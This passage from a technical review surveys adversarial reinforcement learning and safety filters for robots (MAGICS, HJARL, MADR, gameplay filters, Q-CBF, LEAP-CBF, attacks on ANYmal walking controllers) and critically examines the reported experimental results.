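Here ω, θ and ψ are the parameters of the critic, the controller and the adversary. The first term is the ordinary update. The second is the effect of the critic's change on its own error through the controller, and the third is the effect through the adversary.

The terms dθ/dω and dψ/dω, which measure how far each policy would shift if the critic changed, take the most computation. Finding them means solving a system of linear equations whose matrix is built from second derivatives and has one row and one column for every parameter in the two policies. For two policies of 10,000 parameters each, that matrix has 400 million entries.

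The researchers built two versions. One uses advantage actor-critic, an algorithm that learns only from fresh runs, and each corrected gradient step takes about 5.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one. The other uses soft actor-critic, which reuses stored runs and also underlies ISAACS. With the full correction, each step of this version takes about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one, so the researchers replaced the second derivatives with products of first derivatives, which reduced the ratio to about 1.8. This shortcut, the empirical Fisher approximation, doesn't use the exact curvature, so the correction can point in a somewhat wrong direction.

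### What the convergence theorem promises

The theorem says that MAGICS converges, with probability one, to a strict local minimax point of the three-player game if training starts close enough to it. It needs the following conditions:

- Such a point exists, and the gradients change smoothly with the parameters.
- The adversary's learning rate exceeds the controller's by a large enough factor.
- The learning rates shrink over time, but slowly enough that training can still cover any distance.
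- The critic's learning rate becomes vanishingly small compared with the controller's. ISAACS does nearly the opposite and updates the critic more often than the controller.
- Random errors in the gradients average out to zero.

The empirical Fisher approximation probably breaks the last condition, because its errors are systematic. The proof also doesn't establish how close the network's starting parameters must be, and there is no particular reason to expect random ones to be close enough. The researchers show that training can escape from other resting points, but this doesn't ensure that it will reach a good one.

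Even full convergence does not guarantee that the adversary has found the worst disturbance. Suppose that a controller is fixed and its smallest safety margin under a steady sideways push q is 1 + 0.3q − 2q² + q⁴. An adversary that starts with a push of 0.1 and follows the slope downward ends at q = 0.96, where the margin is 0.29, however fast it learns. Any small change to the push from there increases the margin, so the adversary passes its half of the local minimax test and the controller appears safe. But the controller fails at q = −1.04, where the margin is −0.31.

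This is the false-safe problem again, and no known training method removes it in general. Jin and colleagues note that finding a global minimax point is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They also show that a global minimax point need not be a local one. For example, a car between two walls may be safest in the middle, where a push to the left and a push to the right are equally bad. But if the adversary keeps pushing left, the controller gains by moving right, so training does not settle in the middle.

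Another gap between the theorem and the safety value is that the Isaacs equation requires the worst disturbance at every state, while both networks optimize an average over the states in the training records. A poor attack in a rarely visited state therefore barely affects that average. *MAGICS* notes that a local solution over whole policies generally differs from one that is optimal at every state.

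### The tournaments

The researchers compared MAGICS with two simpler methods that left out the critic's correction. One still gave the adversary a higher learning rate, and the other used equal learning rates. Each method produced a controller and an adversary, and every controller then played every adversary in five sets of 100 games.

On the pendulum, the controller and the adversary apply opposing torques to a rod. The controller wins if it swings the rod upright with more than five seconds to spare and then keeps it within 10 degrees of vertical. With the advantage actor-critic version, the controllers won these shares of their games:

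| Controller trained with | Against the MAGICS adversary | Against the adversary trained without the correction | Against the adversary trained with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 78.8% | 67.4% | 74.6% |
| Faster adversary, no correction | 36.4% | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| Equal rates | 59.6% | 58.0% | 53.0% |

The MAGICS controller beat the others against every adversary. The critic's correction accounts for this advantage, since the faster adversary alone produced the weakest of the three controllers.

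In the top row, the MAGICS controller won 78.8% of its games against its own training partner but only 67.4% against the adversary trained without the correction. With 500 games per pairing, this 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The training partner was the weakest of the three opponents the controller faced, so an engineer who tested only against that partner would have estimated the failure rate at 21% instead of 33%. The researchers describe the results between training partners as close to even and take this as evidence that each adversary is strong. That description fits the other two pairs but not this one. Averaged over the three controllers, the MAGICS adversary was also slightly weaker than the other two.

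MAGICS had a smaller advantage over equal learning rates with soft actor-critic, the stronger algorithm. The MAGICS controller won 66.5%, 63.25% and 80.75% of its games against the three adversaries, in the table's order, while the equal-rates controller won 61.25%, 60.25% and 80.25%. The MAGICS controller again did worse against the adversary trained without the correction than against the adversary it was trained with.

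The running robot, Half Cheetah, is a simulated two-legged robot with six joints, and its adversary applies torques at its paws. The score is a reward for running, so it measures performance under attack rather than safety. With advantage actor-critic, the MAGICS controller averaged 1,122 against the equal-rates adversary, compared with 409 for the controller that had trained with that adversary. Part of the difference came from falls: when the adversary tipped the robot too far forward, the MAGICS controller rolled it back onto its feet, while the equal-rates controller left it on its back or face. With soft actor-critic, the MAGICS controller scored about one and a half times as much as the equal-rates one.

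All the opponents in these tournaments came from joint training. None of them trained against the finished MAGICS controller, so the best response to that controller could be stronger than any of them.

### The tugging test

The researchers then used MAGICS to train a safety controller for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state and 12 motors. For comparison, they trained a second controller with ISAACS, using the same network design. Both trained in simulation for 1.5 million steps against tugging forces of up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. On the real robot, each controller served as the fallback in a safety filter based on the critic's value, while a person pulled the robot from different angles.

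The robot with the MAGICS policy stayed on its feet for the whole 25 seconds, with forces peaking above 120 newtons. With the ISAACS policy it fell, although the peak force was below 120 newtons. The MAGICS result is encouraging because 120 newtons is more than twice the training limit of 50 newtons, but forces above that limit lie outside the disturbance set. The person also pulled by hand, so the two policies faced different forces at different moments, and the researchers describe one such comparison without giving a failure rate for either policy.

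### A contest between two robots

In 2026, *Turning Safety into Competence* applied MAGICS to opponents that can do more than tug on a robot. Two Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a safety filter with MAGICS, treating the other robot as the adversary. They then trained the task policy with the filter in place, so that the policy learned to play within the filter's limits.

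With its trained filter, this policy won 76.5% of its simulated games against policies from eight other training methods and completed 90.0% without a safety violation. Four of the eight competitors used the same filter but had trained without it. The filter raised their safe rates by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4, because it kept interrupting policies that had never learned to work with it.

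The study also measured how easily an opponent could exploit each policy. Against the new policy, the strongest opponent in the pool achieved a net win rate (wins minus losses, as a share of games) of 0.11. Against the eight others, the figure ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. True exploitability is measured against the best possible opponent, and the pool contained only policies trained for other matches, so 0.11 is a lower bound. A person then played against the real robot, ten times in each role. The robot scored in seven of its attacks and held the person off in seven of its defences, with two safety violations in attack and one in defence.

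### Computing the adversary on a smaller model

Researchers can avoid the circling by computing the adversary instead of training it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues did this for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, in *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* (2024). The quadrotor's state has 12 dimensions, too many for a grid, but the three angles of its body and their rates of change form a six-dimensional model that a grid can just handle. They solved this smaller game exactly for 21 strengths of disturbance, from zero to twice the controller's own strength. Their method, HJARL, then trains a controller for the full quadrotor. In each run it applies the worst disturbance from one of the 21 solutions, and the strength increases gradually across runs.

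The researchers measured how many steps, out of a maximum of 1,000, each controller kept the quadrotor in the air. They averaged over 30 runs from three training seeds:

| Training method | Computed disturbances | Random disturbances | Constant disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| HJARL | 702 | 901 | 677 |
| No adversary | 287 | 968 | 638 |
| One learned adversary | 253 | 738 | 313 |
| Several learned adversaries | 257 | 802 | 675 |

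HJARL did far better than the other controllers against the computed disturbances, but these came from the same 21 solutions it had trained on. Against random disturbances, the controller trained without an adversary lasted longest. The results vary widely, with standard deviations of up to 474 steps, so the small differences in the last column mean little.

The computation is exact only for the smaller model, which leaves out the quadrotor's position and speed. A gust that tilts the quadrotor slightly but drives it into the ground may look harmless in that model. The learned controller may also have weaknesses that the computed disturbances don't expose, as with the race car.

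A game between two small wheeled robots illustrates the risk. The defender had to catch an attacker before it reached its destination, and an ideal defender would have succeeded from all seven starting positions. The defender trained with HJARL won six of the seven games against a computed attacker but only four against an attacker steered by a person. Solving the game exactly for both robots would have taken about 120 gigabytes, so Hu and colleagues had computed the attacker's moves without taking the defender into account. The computed attacker therefore drove to its destination without trying to dodge the defender, as a person steering it could.

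### One value network for both players

*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) keeps both players but replaces their separate networks with a single network that estimates the safety value. Both players' actions follow from the slope of this estimate. The controller takes the action that raises the value fastest, and the adversary takes the one that lowers it fastest. This leaves no adversary network that could fall behind in training, but if the value estimate leaves out a danger, the adversary's attacks will too.

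To find such dangers, MADR adds a search by model-predictive control, a technique that simulates many action sequences and keeps the best. From a random state, the program tries 100 disturbance sequences against the current controller, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats the search around it ten times. It searches the same way for the controller's best actions against the current adversary. Each search simulates 0.2 seconds and uses the network's estimate for the time after that. MADR then trains the network to match the search results and to satisfy the Isaacs equation at sampled points. The earlier method DeepReach uses only the equation.

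On a simulated 13-dimensional quadrotor that had to avoid a pillar in strong wind, MADR kept 98.9% of 100,000 runs safe, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS. Training MADR took 4.2 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1.7 hours for DeepReach.

A six-dimensional chase between two cars allows a more informative comparison, because Teoh and colleagues could compute the exact answer on a grid. The unsafe states, from which the pursuer can force a capture, make up 7.51% of the region they examined. MADR classified 7.82% as unsafe, which is slightly cautious. DeepReach classified 4.60% as unsafe and ISAACS only 0.37%, so ISAACS counted at least 95% of the truly unsafe states as safe. Teoh and colleagues trained ISAACS themselves, with MADR's network design and number of iterations, and more careful tuning might have improved it. Still, its error here is much larger than the 1.4% that Hsu and colleagues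 reported for the race car, so the accuracy on the race car does not carry over to other games of similar size.

Teoh and colleagues also started 100 chases just inside the exact safe set and counted how many evaders each pursuer caught:

| Evader | Caught by its own training partner | Caught by the exact pursuer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 10 | 10 |
| MADR | 17 | 17 |
| DeepReach | 45 | 71 |
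| ISAACS | 32 | 60 |

The ISAACS evader lost 32 chases to the pursuer it trained with and 60 to the exact pursuer, so here too, testing against the training partner missed much of the controller's weakness. MADR's pursuer caught the MADR evader in as many chases as the exact pursuer did. In theory the exact evader should never lose from these states, so its ten losses are probably due to grid errors.

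A chase between two drones has 20 dimensions in total, and no exact pursuer exists to compare with. MADR's own pursuer caught its evader in 4 of 100 runs, and a variant that also tries to stay close caught it in 7. MADR has no proof of convergence and no bound on its errors. Unlike adversarial reinforcement learning, it also needs the equations of motion, and the control and disturbance must enter them linearly.

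### Starting conditions that training neglects

A good adversary helps little in situations that rarely come up in training. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually chooses a distribution of starting states and conditions, such as speed or road grip, and training maximizes the average result over it. If a dangerous but solvable condition comes up in one run in 1,000, a policy that always fails there can still be safe in 99.9% of runs. Such conditions are often hard to learn as well. Suppose one requires ten correct choices in a row, and an untrained policy gets each right half the time. The policy then succeeds in about one of every 1,000 runs with that condition, or about one in a million runs overall.

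Letting an adversary choose the starting condition instead causes a problem when some conditions are impossible for any controller. One example, from So and colleagues, is a car that starts at high speed in an extreme snowstorm. An unrestricted adversary would always pick that case, every policy would fail equally, and the controller would learn nothing about the cases it could handle. In the one-dimensional system from the first section, the adversary would start every run at |x| = 2, far outside the safe set. Excluding the impossible conditions in advance would require knowing the safe set, which the analysis is supposed to find.

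Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, learns which conditions are solvable while it trains the controller. It relies on an asymmetry in the evidence. In a deterministic simulation, one safe run proves that a condition is solvable, while a failed run may only mean that the controller isn't good enough yet. A classifier network learns from both kinds of run but gives extra weight to the proven successes. Training then draws its starting conditions from three sources:

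- the designer's original distribution
- conditions that the classifier doesn't yet consider solvable
- conditions the controller has solved before but now handles badly

In one test, a simulated one-legged robot had to avoid falling into a small gap between two platforms. Once the robot could handle the flat ground, the method devoted about a third of its runs to the gap, and the robot eventually learned to avoid falling in. It never learned this with an existing method that favours conditions where its value estimates disagree. Across the tasks, controllers trained with the new method covered over 50% more of the difficult conditions than those from the best existing method. An adversary that chose only the starting condition also often found difficult cases, but its training was unstable, and the resulting controllers failed on more of the easy cases than those from any other method.

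These figures count a condition as solvable only if at least one of the tested methods solved it. Any condition that none of them solved is missing from the total, so the true coverage may be lower.

The method also can't be added to ISAACS or MAGICS as is. It assumes that a condition stays fixed during a run and that the controller has access to it. When an adversary chooses disturbances at every step, a safe run no longer proves that a condition is solvable, so the classifier would learn to treat some false-safe states as proven successes.

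## A four-legged robot that checks each action against a simulated adversary

One of the race car's filters, the direct rollout, simulated a run against the learned adversary before each action. In 2024 Nguyen and colleagues built a filter of this kind, called a *gameplay filter*, for two walking robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2. Each robot's state has 36 dimensions: six for the position and orientation of the torso, 12 for the joint angles, and 18 for the rates of change of all these. Nobody can compute the exact safe set of a system this large. Earlier safety filters for legged robots relied on simplified models that are accurate only near a normal gait, so they stopped working once a push knocked the robot out of it.

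### A game with a safe place to finish

The robot fails when any part other than a foot touches the ground. The safety margin is the smaller of two clearances: how far the torso's lowest corner is above a height of 10 centimetres, and how far the lowest knee is above 5 centimetres. At each step the controller adjusts the 12 joint angles, and the adversary applies a force of up to 50 newtons to the torso, choosing its direction and where it acts.

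To win, the robot must also reach a target without falling, which makes the game a reach-avoid problem. The target is a low crouch, with all four feet on the ground and the torso almost still, that a simple position controller can hold. Nguyen and colleagues chose the crouch by experiment and did not prove that it is safe against every allowed push.

Without the target, a policy trained only to avoid falling overreacted on the real S40 and flipped the robot over before anyone had pulled on it. In simulation, the filter with the target kept the robot safe at every horizon the researchers tried, and shorter horizons only made it intervene more often. A filter that checked only for falls did worse than no filter when the horizon was short, because it approved actions that led to a fall just after the last simulated step.

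The researchers trained the two policies and the critic with ISAACS, adding the target margin to the critic's update. In some runs the adversary learned to push from only one side, which left the controller weak against pushes from the other. An early version of the paper describes correcting this by simulating mirrored copies of the recorded pushes and training on both sets. This works because the robot's left and right sides are alike, but it would not reveal an attack that the adversary had missed on both sides. The researchers used the same training settings for both robots and changed little besides the physical model.

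### One control cycle

While the robot walks, the filter repeats these steps:

1. The robot sends its estimated state and the proposed task policy to a nearby computer.
2. A physics simulator starts from that state and runs the task policy for ten steps, or 0.1 seconds, while the learned adversary pushes.
3. The fallback policy then takes over in the simulation. The adversary keeps pushing until the simulated robot reaches the crouch or falls, or until the simulation has covered three seconds.
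4. If the simulated robot reached the crouch without falling, the task policy controls the real robot for the next ten steps. Otherwise the fallback policy does.

In the basic version, the task policy acts for only one simulated step. The ten-step version accounts for computation time, since the robot keeps walking while it waits.

The robot called the computer about 3.5 times a second, or once every 0.29 seconds. The wireless link accounted for about 70% of that delay, leaving just under 0.1 seconds to simulate three seconds of walking on one core of a laptop processor. Nguyen and colleagues expect a computer on the robot to be about as fast overall, because it would not need the link. The reported timings are hard to reconcile, though. Each decision covered ten steps, or 0.1 seconds, but at 3.5 calls a second it would have had to last nearly three times that long.

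### What a simulated match proves

The filter simulates the robot against one adversary instead of all possible disturbances because a controller that stays safe against the worst adversary also stays safe against every other. This avoids the large reachable sets of the race car's robust filter, but the reasoning holds only if the learned adversary is the best response to the fallback policy.

A simulated fall proves that, in the simulator, some allowed pushes would bring the robot down if the task policy went ahead and the fallback policy then took over. The filter can record the fall so that an engineer can see why it intervened. The filter also intervenes when the simulated robot stays up but doesn't reach the crouch in time, and then there is no fall to record. If the robot reaches the crouch in time without falling, that proves only that this particular adversary failed.

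A critic-based filter can be wrong in more ways than the gameplay filter because it uses a single number to predict the combined effect of the fallback policy, the physics and the disturbance. The gameplay filter runs the actual fallback policy in a physics simulator, so if the simulator is accurate, the only remaining source of error is the guess about the disturbance.

### Pulling on the robots

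In the physical tests, a person pulled the S40 with a rope attached to a force gauge while the robot walked across a flat floor. In a separate test, the robot crossed uneven ground with a 15-degree slope and two foam mounds, 5 and 15 centimetres high. The policies had trained only on flat ground, so the uneven ground was outside the disturbance set.

| Measure on the S40 | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
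|---|---|---|---|
| Rope test: runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Rope test: pulls withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Rope test: pulls withstood, up to about 55 newtons | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Rope test: share of steps with the fallback in control | 17% | 10% | none |
| Uneven ground: runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Uneven ground: average time in successful runs | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

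With the gameplay filter, each of the three failed runs included a pull of at least 52.7 newtons, just above the training limit. With the critic filter, one run failed although no pull exceeded 40 newtons, so that filter failed inside the disturbance set. The direction and timing of a pull must matter as well as its strength, because the peak force averaged 67.5 newtons in the gameplay filter's successful runs and 59.8 in its failed ones.

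Nguyen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from small differences in these tests, since nobody can pull a rope the same way twice. Seven safe runs against four could well be due to chance. The result on uneven ground is clearer, though the robot took two and a half times as long to cross as it did without a filter.

With the gameplay filter, the Go2 stayed up in eight of ten rope tests, including all five in which the pulls stayed within 50 newtons. Both falls involved more than 100 newtons, and in one successful run the force reached 215 newtons. The unfiltered task policy, a simple hand-written gait, fell every time. The manufacturer's walking controller did almost as well as the filtered robot, staying up in seven of ten runs, again including all five within the limit. Its falls involved at least 94 newtons. The filter therefore made a fragile gait about as stable as a good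 commercial one, but the test doesn't show whether it would improve the commercial one.

To isolate the effect of training with an adversary, the researchers pulled the S40 from four directions until it fell. The adversarially trained controller withstood between 100 and 150 newtons depending on the direction, while one trained with domain randomization withstood between 43 and 72. A disturbance here consists of six numbers, and random draws rarely produce a combination that makes a damaging push. The fixed crouch withstood between 140 and 174 newtons, so it is a sensible posture for the fallback policy to end in.

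When Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary against the finished filter in simulation, the robot stayed safe in only 3% of runs, compared with 84 to 89% under random pushes. If the filter's own adversary had been the strongest possible opponent for the fallback policy, the filter would have handed over control while the fallback could still keep the robot safe. The low rate suggests that the filter's adversary misses serious attacks, or that the crouch is less safe than the researchers assumed. The rope tests could not have exposed this weakness, because a person pulling by hand does not search for the worst moment and direction.

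Later work still simulates before acting. *Turning Safety into Competence* used a learned adversary inside its runtime filter to simulate the opposing robot's worst action. *Shield-Loco* (2026) also simulates a quadruped's full physics, but it searches for safe footholds. Its safety violations happened between footholds, when a leg swung through a forbidden position on its way to a safe one. It has no theoretical guarantee of safety either.

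### Intervening before the last moment

A gameplay filter gives full control either to the task policy or to the fallback policy. A filter of this type waits until the last moment and then changes the action abruptly. Near the edge of the safe set, it can switch back and forth many times without the robot getting anywhere. Oh and colleagues developed a more gradual filter in 2026, based on a *control barrier function*. This is a function h(x) with two properties. It is negative everywhere in the failure set, and wherever it is zero or more, the controller has an action that keeps it from dropping too far in one step:

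max over u, min over d, of h(f(x, u, d)) ≥ β(h(x))

The function β sets how much of h must remain after the step. It increases from β(0) = 0. If β(r) = 0.5r, for example, one step may reduce h by at most half.

Engineers usually construct h by hand from the equations of motion, and the result often protects only part of the safe set. Oh and colleagues proved that the safety value V is itself a valid control barrier function and protects the whole safe set, as long as β(r) is never larger than r. Their filter, the robust Q-CBF, chooses the action closest to the task policy's that satisfies

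min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

Here Q(x, u, d) is the smaller of the current safety margin and the safety value of the next state. The critic already estimates Q, so the filter needs no equations of motion at runtime.

If the values are exact, the filter always has at least one action it can allow. The ideal fallback action keeps Q at or above V(x) whatever the disturbance, and V(x) is at least β(V(x)), so this action always passes. Any other action that passes leads to a state whose value is at least β(V(x)), which is nonnegative. The next state is therefore also in the safe set, and the same argument applies there.

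A robot walking towards a wall shows the difference from switching. Suppose it can move up to 1 metre per step in either direction, a disturbance can shift it by up to 0.1 metres, and it fails if it passes the wall. Its safety value is then simply its distance from the wall, because it can always back away. The task policy wants to move 0.5 metres closer at every step. In this table no disturbance actually occurs, although both filters allow for one, and β(r) = 0.5r:

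| Step | Switching filter: distance | Switching filter: move | Q-CBF: distance | Q-CBF: move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +1.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 0.5 | +1.0 | 0.25 | −0.025 |

The switching filter lets the robot move at full speed until its next step could hit the wall, then sends it back a metre. With the Q-CBF, the robot slows and settles 0.2 metres from the wall.

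Slowing down early also gives some protection against errors in the critic. Suppose the critic overestimates every value by 0.1. The switching filter then approves a move from 0.5 metres to the wall, and a single disturbance during that move causes a failure. The Q-CBF lets the robot settle at 0.1 metres. One full disturbance from there takes it only to the wall, though a second in a row takes it past.

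*Safety with Agency* tested an earlier Q-CBF, which did not account for disturbances, in a study where it assisted people driving a car. The 83 participants reported more control, comfort and satisfaction with it than with a conventional safety filter, and it was at least as safe.

### An adversary for actions no policy would choose

On a pendulum, a computer can try many disturbances and take the lowest Q. The robot's filter needs this minimum for every action it considers, and searching for it this way takes too long when the disturbance has many dimensions. Oh and colleagues therefore train an adversary network that receives the state and the proposed action and returns a damaging push. One pass through this network and one through the critic then estimate the minimum.

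The adversary from joint training isn't suitable for this job. Even with the faster learning rate that *MAGICS* gives the adversary, it learns to respond to one controller and mostly encounters that controller's actions. The Q-CBF searches through other actions for one that passes the check and stays close to the task policy's action. Suppose the critic would rate a sharp turn as unsafe under a push from the left, but no controller in training turned that sharply. The adversary may answer with a harmless push from the right. The turn then passes, and the filter may pick it because the adversary responds badly to it.

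To close this gap, Oh and colleagues train the adversary further on actions from many controllers, taken from different stages of several training runs with different random seeds. The adversary learns to lower the critic's estimate for all of these controllers' actions, which gives it a better chance of responding well to whatever the filter proposes.

This extra training cannot correct the critic. The adversary looks for the push that the critic rates as most harmful, which may not be the push that does the most harm in the simulator. If the critic has never learned that a certain push trips the robot, retraining will not steer the adversary toward that push.

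The robustness result for the learned filter is also narrow. It assumes that no small change to the adversary network's parameters would lower Q in any state, for any action. This almost directly implies that an action that passes the check with this adversary also passes with every adversary whose parameters are close enough. The result does not cover very different attacks, such as a push from the other side, and it doesn't guarantee that the robot stays up, because Q is only an estimate.

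### Fifty runs against a familiar opponent

In the simulated quadruped test from the race car section, a Go2 walked towards a goal under pushes of up to 50 newtons. It stayed safe in all 50 runs with the Q-CBF, in 38% of runs with the switching filter, and in 16% without a filter. It also made steady progress with the Q-CBF, but very little with the switching filter, because that filter alternated so often between the two policies.

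The pushes in all three tests came from the adversary trained against many controllers. The Q-CBF uses this same network to check each action before approving it, so it correctly predicted the push that would follow. The switching filter had no comparable advantage because its fallback policy was trained with a different adversary. The 100% result therefore shows that the Q-CBF can find safe actions when it predicts the adversary correctly, and that its critic is accurate enough to do this. The result gives little information about adversaries that behave differently from the simulated one, and even against this one, 50 runs can't rule out a failure rate of a few percent.

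The gap between 38% and 100% is still large, and gradual intervention probably explains part of it. The researchers could find out how much by freezing each filter and training a separate adversary against it, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their own filter.

The pendulum test described in the race car section came closer to this, because an attack computed on a grid doesn't depend on the filter's predictions. But the pendulum has only two state variables, and its motor can exert ten times as much torque as the disturbance. A grid can't provide such an attack for the 36-dimensional robot.

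### Measuring the effort needed to cause failure

The methods so far limit the disturbance at each step, and an adversary may push at that limit forever. A limit that covers rare, hard knocks therefore also allows a constant hard push, and a controller prepared for that can be far too cautious. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, limit the total effort instead. They fix a fallback policy and ask how much disturbance, added up over time, it takes to make the system fail:

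J(x) = the smallest total effort that leads from x to failure under the fallback policy

They call this quantity the Least-Effort Adversarial Potential. It is zero in the failure set and infinite where no disturbance can cause failure.

The one-dimensional system x′ = 2x + u + d, which fails when |x| exceeds 2, shows how the two limits differ. Let the fallback be u = −2x, capped at full force, and let the effort be the sum of |d|. The fallback can't bring the state back once |x| exceeds 1, so an attacker only needs to push it past that point, which takes a total effort of just over 1 from x = 0 and just over 0.6 from x = 0.7. Under the old limit of 0.4 per step, x = 0.7 was unsafe because the attacker could keep pushing for as many steps as necessary. With a total budget of 0.5, it is safe. A single push of 0.9 at x = 0 exceeds the old limit but does no harm, since the state moves to 0.9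 and then returns to zero through 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.

In the simplest version of the filter, the task policy acts while J(x) is above a chosen threshold D, and the fallback takes over when J(x) falls to D. If the system starts with J(x) at D or more, So and colleagues prove that no disturbance with a total effort below D can cause a failure. Before a failure, J must fall from D to zero. The fallback is in control from the last moment J equals D, and by the definition of J, causing a failure from there takes a total effort of at least D.

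The proof limits only the effort since J(x) last equalled D, so the budget effectively resets when the robot recovers between knocks. Taken literally, the budget would cover the entire run, and even a light breeze would eventually use it up.

The adversary learns to cause failure with as little effort as possible. Because effort is summed over time, standard reinforcement learning works without the special equations for a smallest margin. The fallback then trains on undisturbed runs to keep J as high as possible, and the adversary trains once more against the final fallback.

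As with the earlier methods, the dangerous errors come from a weak adversary. If it misses the lowest-cost attack, J is based on a higher-cost one and is too high. If it finds no way to cause failure from some state, the method assigns that state a large preset value, which makes the state look like one of the safest even if the adversary searched poorly.

So and colleagues compared LEAP-CBF with several filters, including one trained with ISAACS, in three simulated tasks:

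- A car steered towards a goal past an obstacle while noise disturbed its steering. Among settings that were safe in at least 95% of runs, LEAP-CBF reached the goal fastest as the noise increased.
- A robot crossed a crowd of five faster agents, which an adversary could briefly push towards it. LEAP-CBF gave a better balance between avoiding collisions and finishing than ISAACS did at any of the disturbance limits tested. Low limits left ISAACS too vulnerable, and high ones kept the robot from making progress.
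- Six agents swapped places while their motors responded with a delay that was absent in training. ISAACS kept up at moderate delays but got much worse at long ones.

In the hardware test, a Go2 walked between four waypoints while a small drone kept turning towards it at random. LEAP-CBF had the highest safety rate and got closest to the final waypoint within 30 seconds, with ISAACS second. The filter treated the Go2 as a simple vehicle that drives and turns, and the robot's own controller handled balance. The experiment therefore tested collision avoidance, and is not evidence that the method could find the smallest disturbance that would knock over a robot with a 36-dimensional state. Some of the disturbances were also brief and strong, which suits a limit on total disturbance better than a limit per step.

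The proofs apply to the exact J. The guarantees "do not automatically extend to the learned certificate", according to So and colleagues, because they estimate J with a heuristic that may not converge to the right value. They also have not proved that alternately training the fallback and the adversary converges, although one round was enough in all their experiments.

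## Attacking a finished walking controller

Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary against their finished filter as a final check. Shi, Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich made this kind of attack their main method in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024). They froze walking controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and trained adversaries to make the robot fall. Only the adversary learns, searching for the best response to one fixed controller, so training can't circle as it can when both learn together.

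The researchers attacked two controllers. The simpler one walks without sensing the terrain ahead. Its input is 48 numbers, including the requested speed, the direction of gravity and the joint angles. The other, by Miki and colleagues, also receives 208 terrain heights and a short history of joint measurements. It rarely fails in the field. Team CERBERUS used it to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves.

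### Three channels of attack

A force of 10,000 newtons would topple any robot of this size and reveal nothing about its controller. Shi and colleagues therefore used their field experience to choose disturbances that a robot could plausibly meet. For the competition controller they allowed three channels:

| Channel | What the adversary changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | The speed and turning rate that the controller is told to follow | 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways, 0.5 rad/s turning |
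| Orientation errors | The roll, pitch and yaw that the controller receives | 3 degrees each |
| Pushes | Unseen forces on the feet, as in stumbling or slipping | 15 newtons |

The 3-degree limit comes from motion-capture measurements on a flat indoor floor, which showed peak errors of almost 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its orientation. The robot computes this estimate partly from an inertial sensor. The researchers left out errors in the joint sensors because they are negligible on modern hardware. They also did not attack the terrain heights, because reinforcement learning may be a poor way to produce attacks with 208 numbers per step.

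Each disturbance can change by at most a tenth of its limit per 0.02-second control step. An orientation error therefore takes at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its limit of 3 degrees.

### The adversary's reward

At every step until the robot fails, the adversary receives

r = −1 + c₁ g_z + c₂ (ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃ Σ max(0, |τ_j| / τ_lim,j − 1)

The −1 penalty at each step expresses the goal of making the robot fall early, since an earlier fall means fewer penalties. A sum of scores is usually a poor measure of safety, but this one counts the steps that the robot survives.

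Early in training, however, the robot almost never falls. Without falls, every run earns the same total, and the adversary has nothing to learn from. The other terms reward partial progress toward a fall. The quantity g_z is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises as it tips, while ω_x and ω_y are the torso's rolling and pitching speeds. The last term grows when the torque τ_j at any joint exceeds a soft limit.

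These extra terms can also compete with the goal. For causing falls, Shi and colleagues list the weights c₁ = 0.1, c₂ = 0.05 and c₃ = 5. While the robot is upright, the first two reward terms sum to −1.1 per step. Holding a single joint 22% above its torque limit adds 1.1, which cancels them, so an adversary that could keep it there would gain nothing by toppling the robot.

The researchers also penalize abrupt attacks. Without this penalty, the adversary learned to switch between the largest positive and negative disturbances, which real estimation errors don't do. To compute the penalty, they add up the absolute weights feeding each unit in a network layer and take the layer's largest total. The penalty is proportional to the product of these totals across layers, which limits how strongly the output can react to the input. For example, if the totals for three layers are 3, 2 and 0.5, the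 product is 3, so changing every input by 0.01 can change an output by at most 0.03.

Because the adversary is smooth, the search misses some attacks that the limits allow, and the worst disturbance is often abrupt. In the one-dimensional system from the first section, the worst disturbance jumps from −0.4 to +0.4 as x passes zero, and a smooth adversary can only approximate that jump. Leaving out abrupt attacks seems reasonable for orientation errors, which the researchers measured, but a foot that hits a stone can receive a very sudden push.

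### Random tests, volunteers and a competition robot

The first experiment used the simple controller, walking at 0.4 m/s on flat ground in simulation. The adversary pushed the torso with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. For comparison, the researchers ran four standard tests with the same range of forces:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
- a new random push every two seconds
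- a push of maximum strength in a new random direction every two seconds
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made it fall every time. The results are compatible because the 1,000 trials suggest only that pushes chosen this way topple the robot less than about 0.3% of the time. They don't show whether a more effective sequence of pushes exists.

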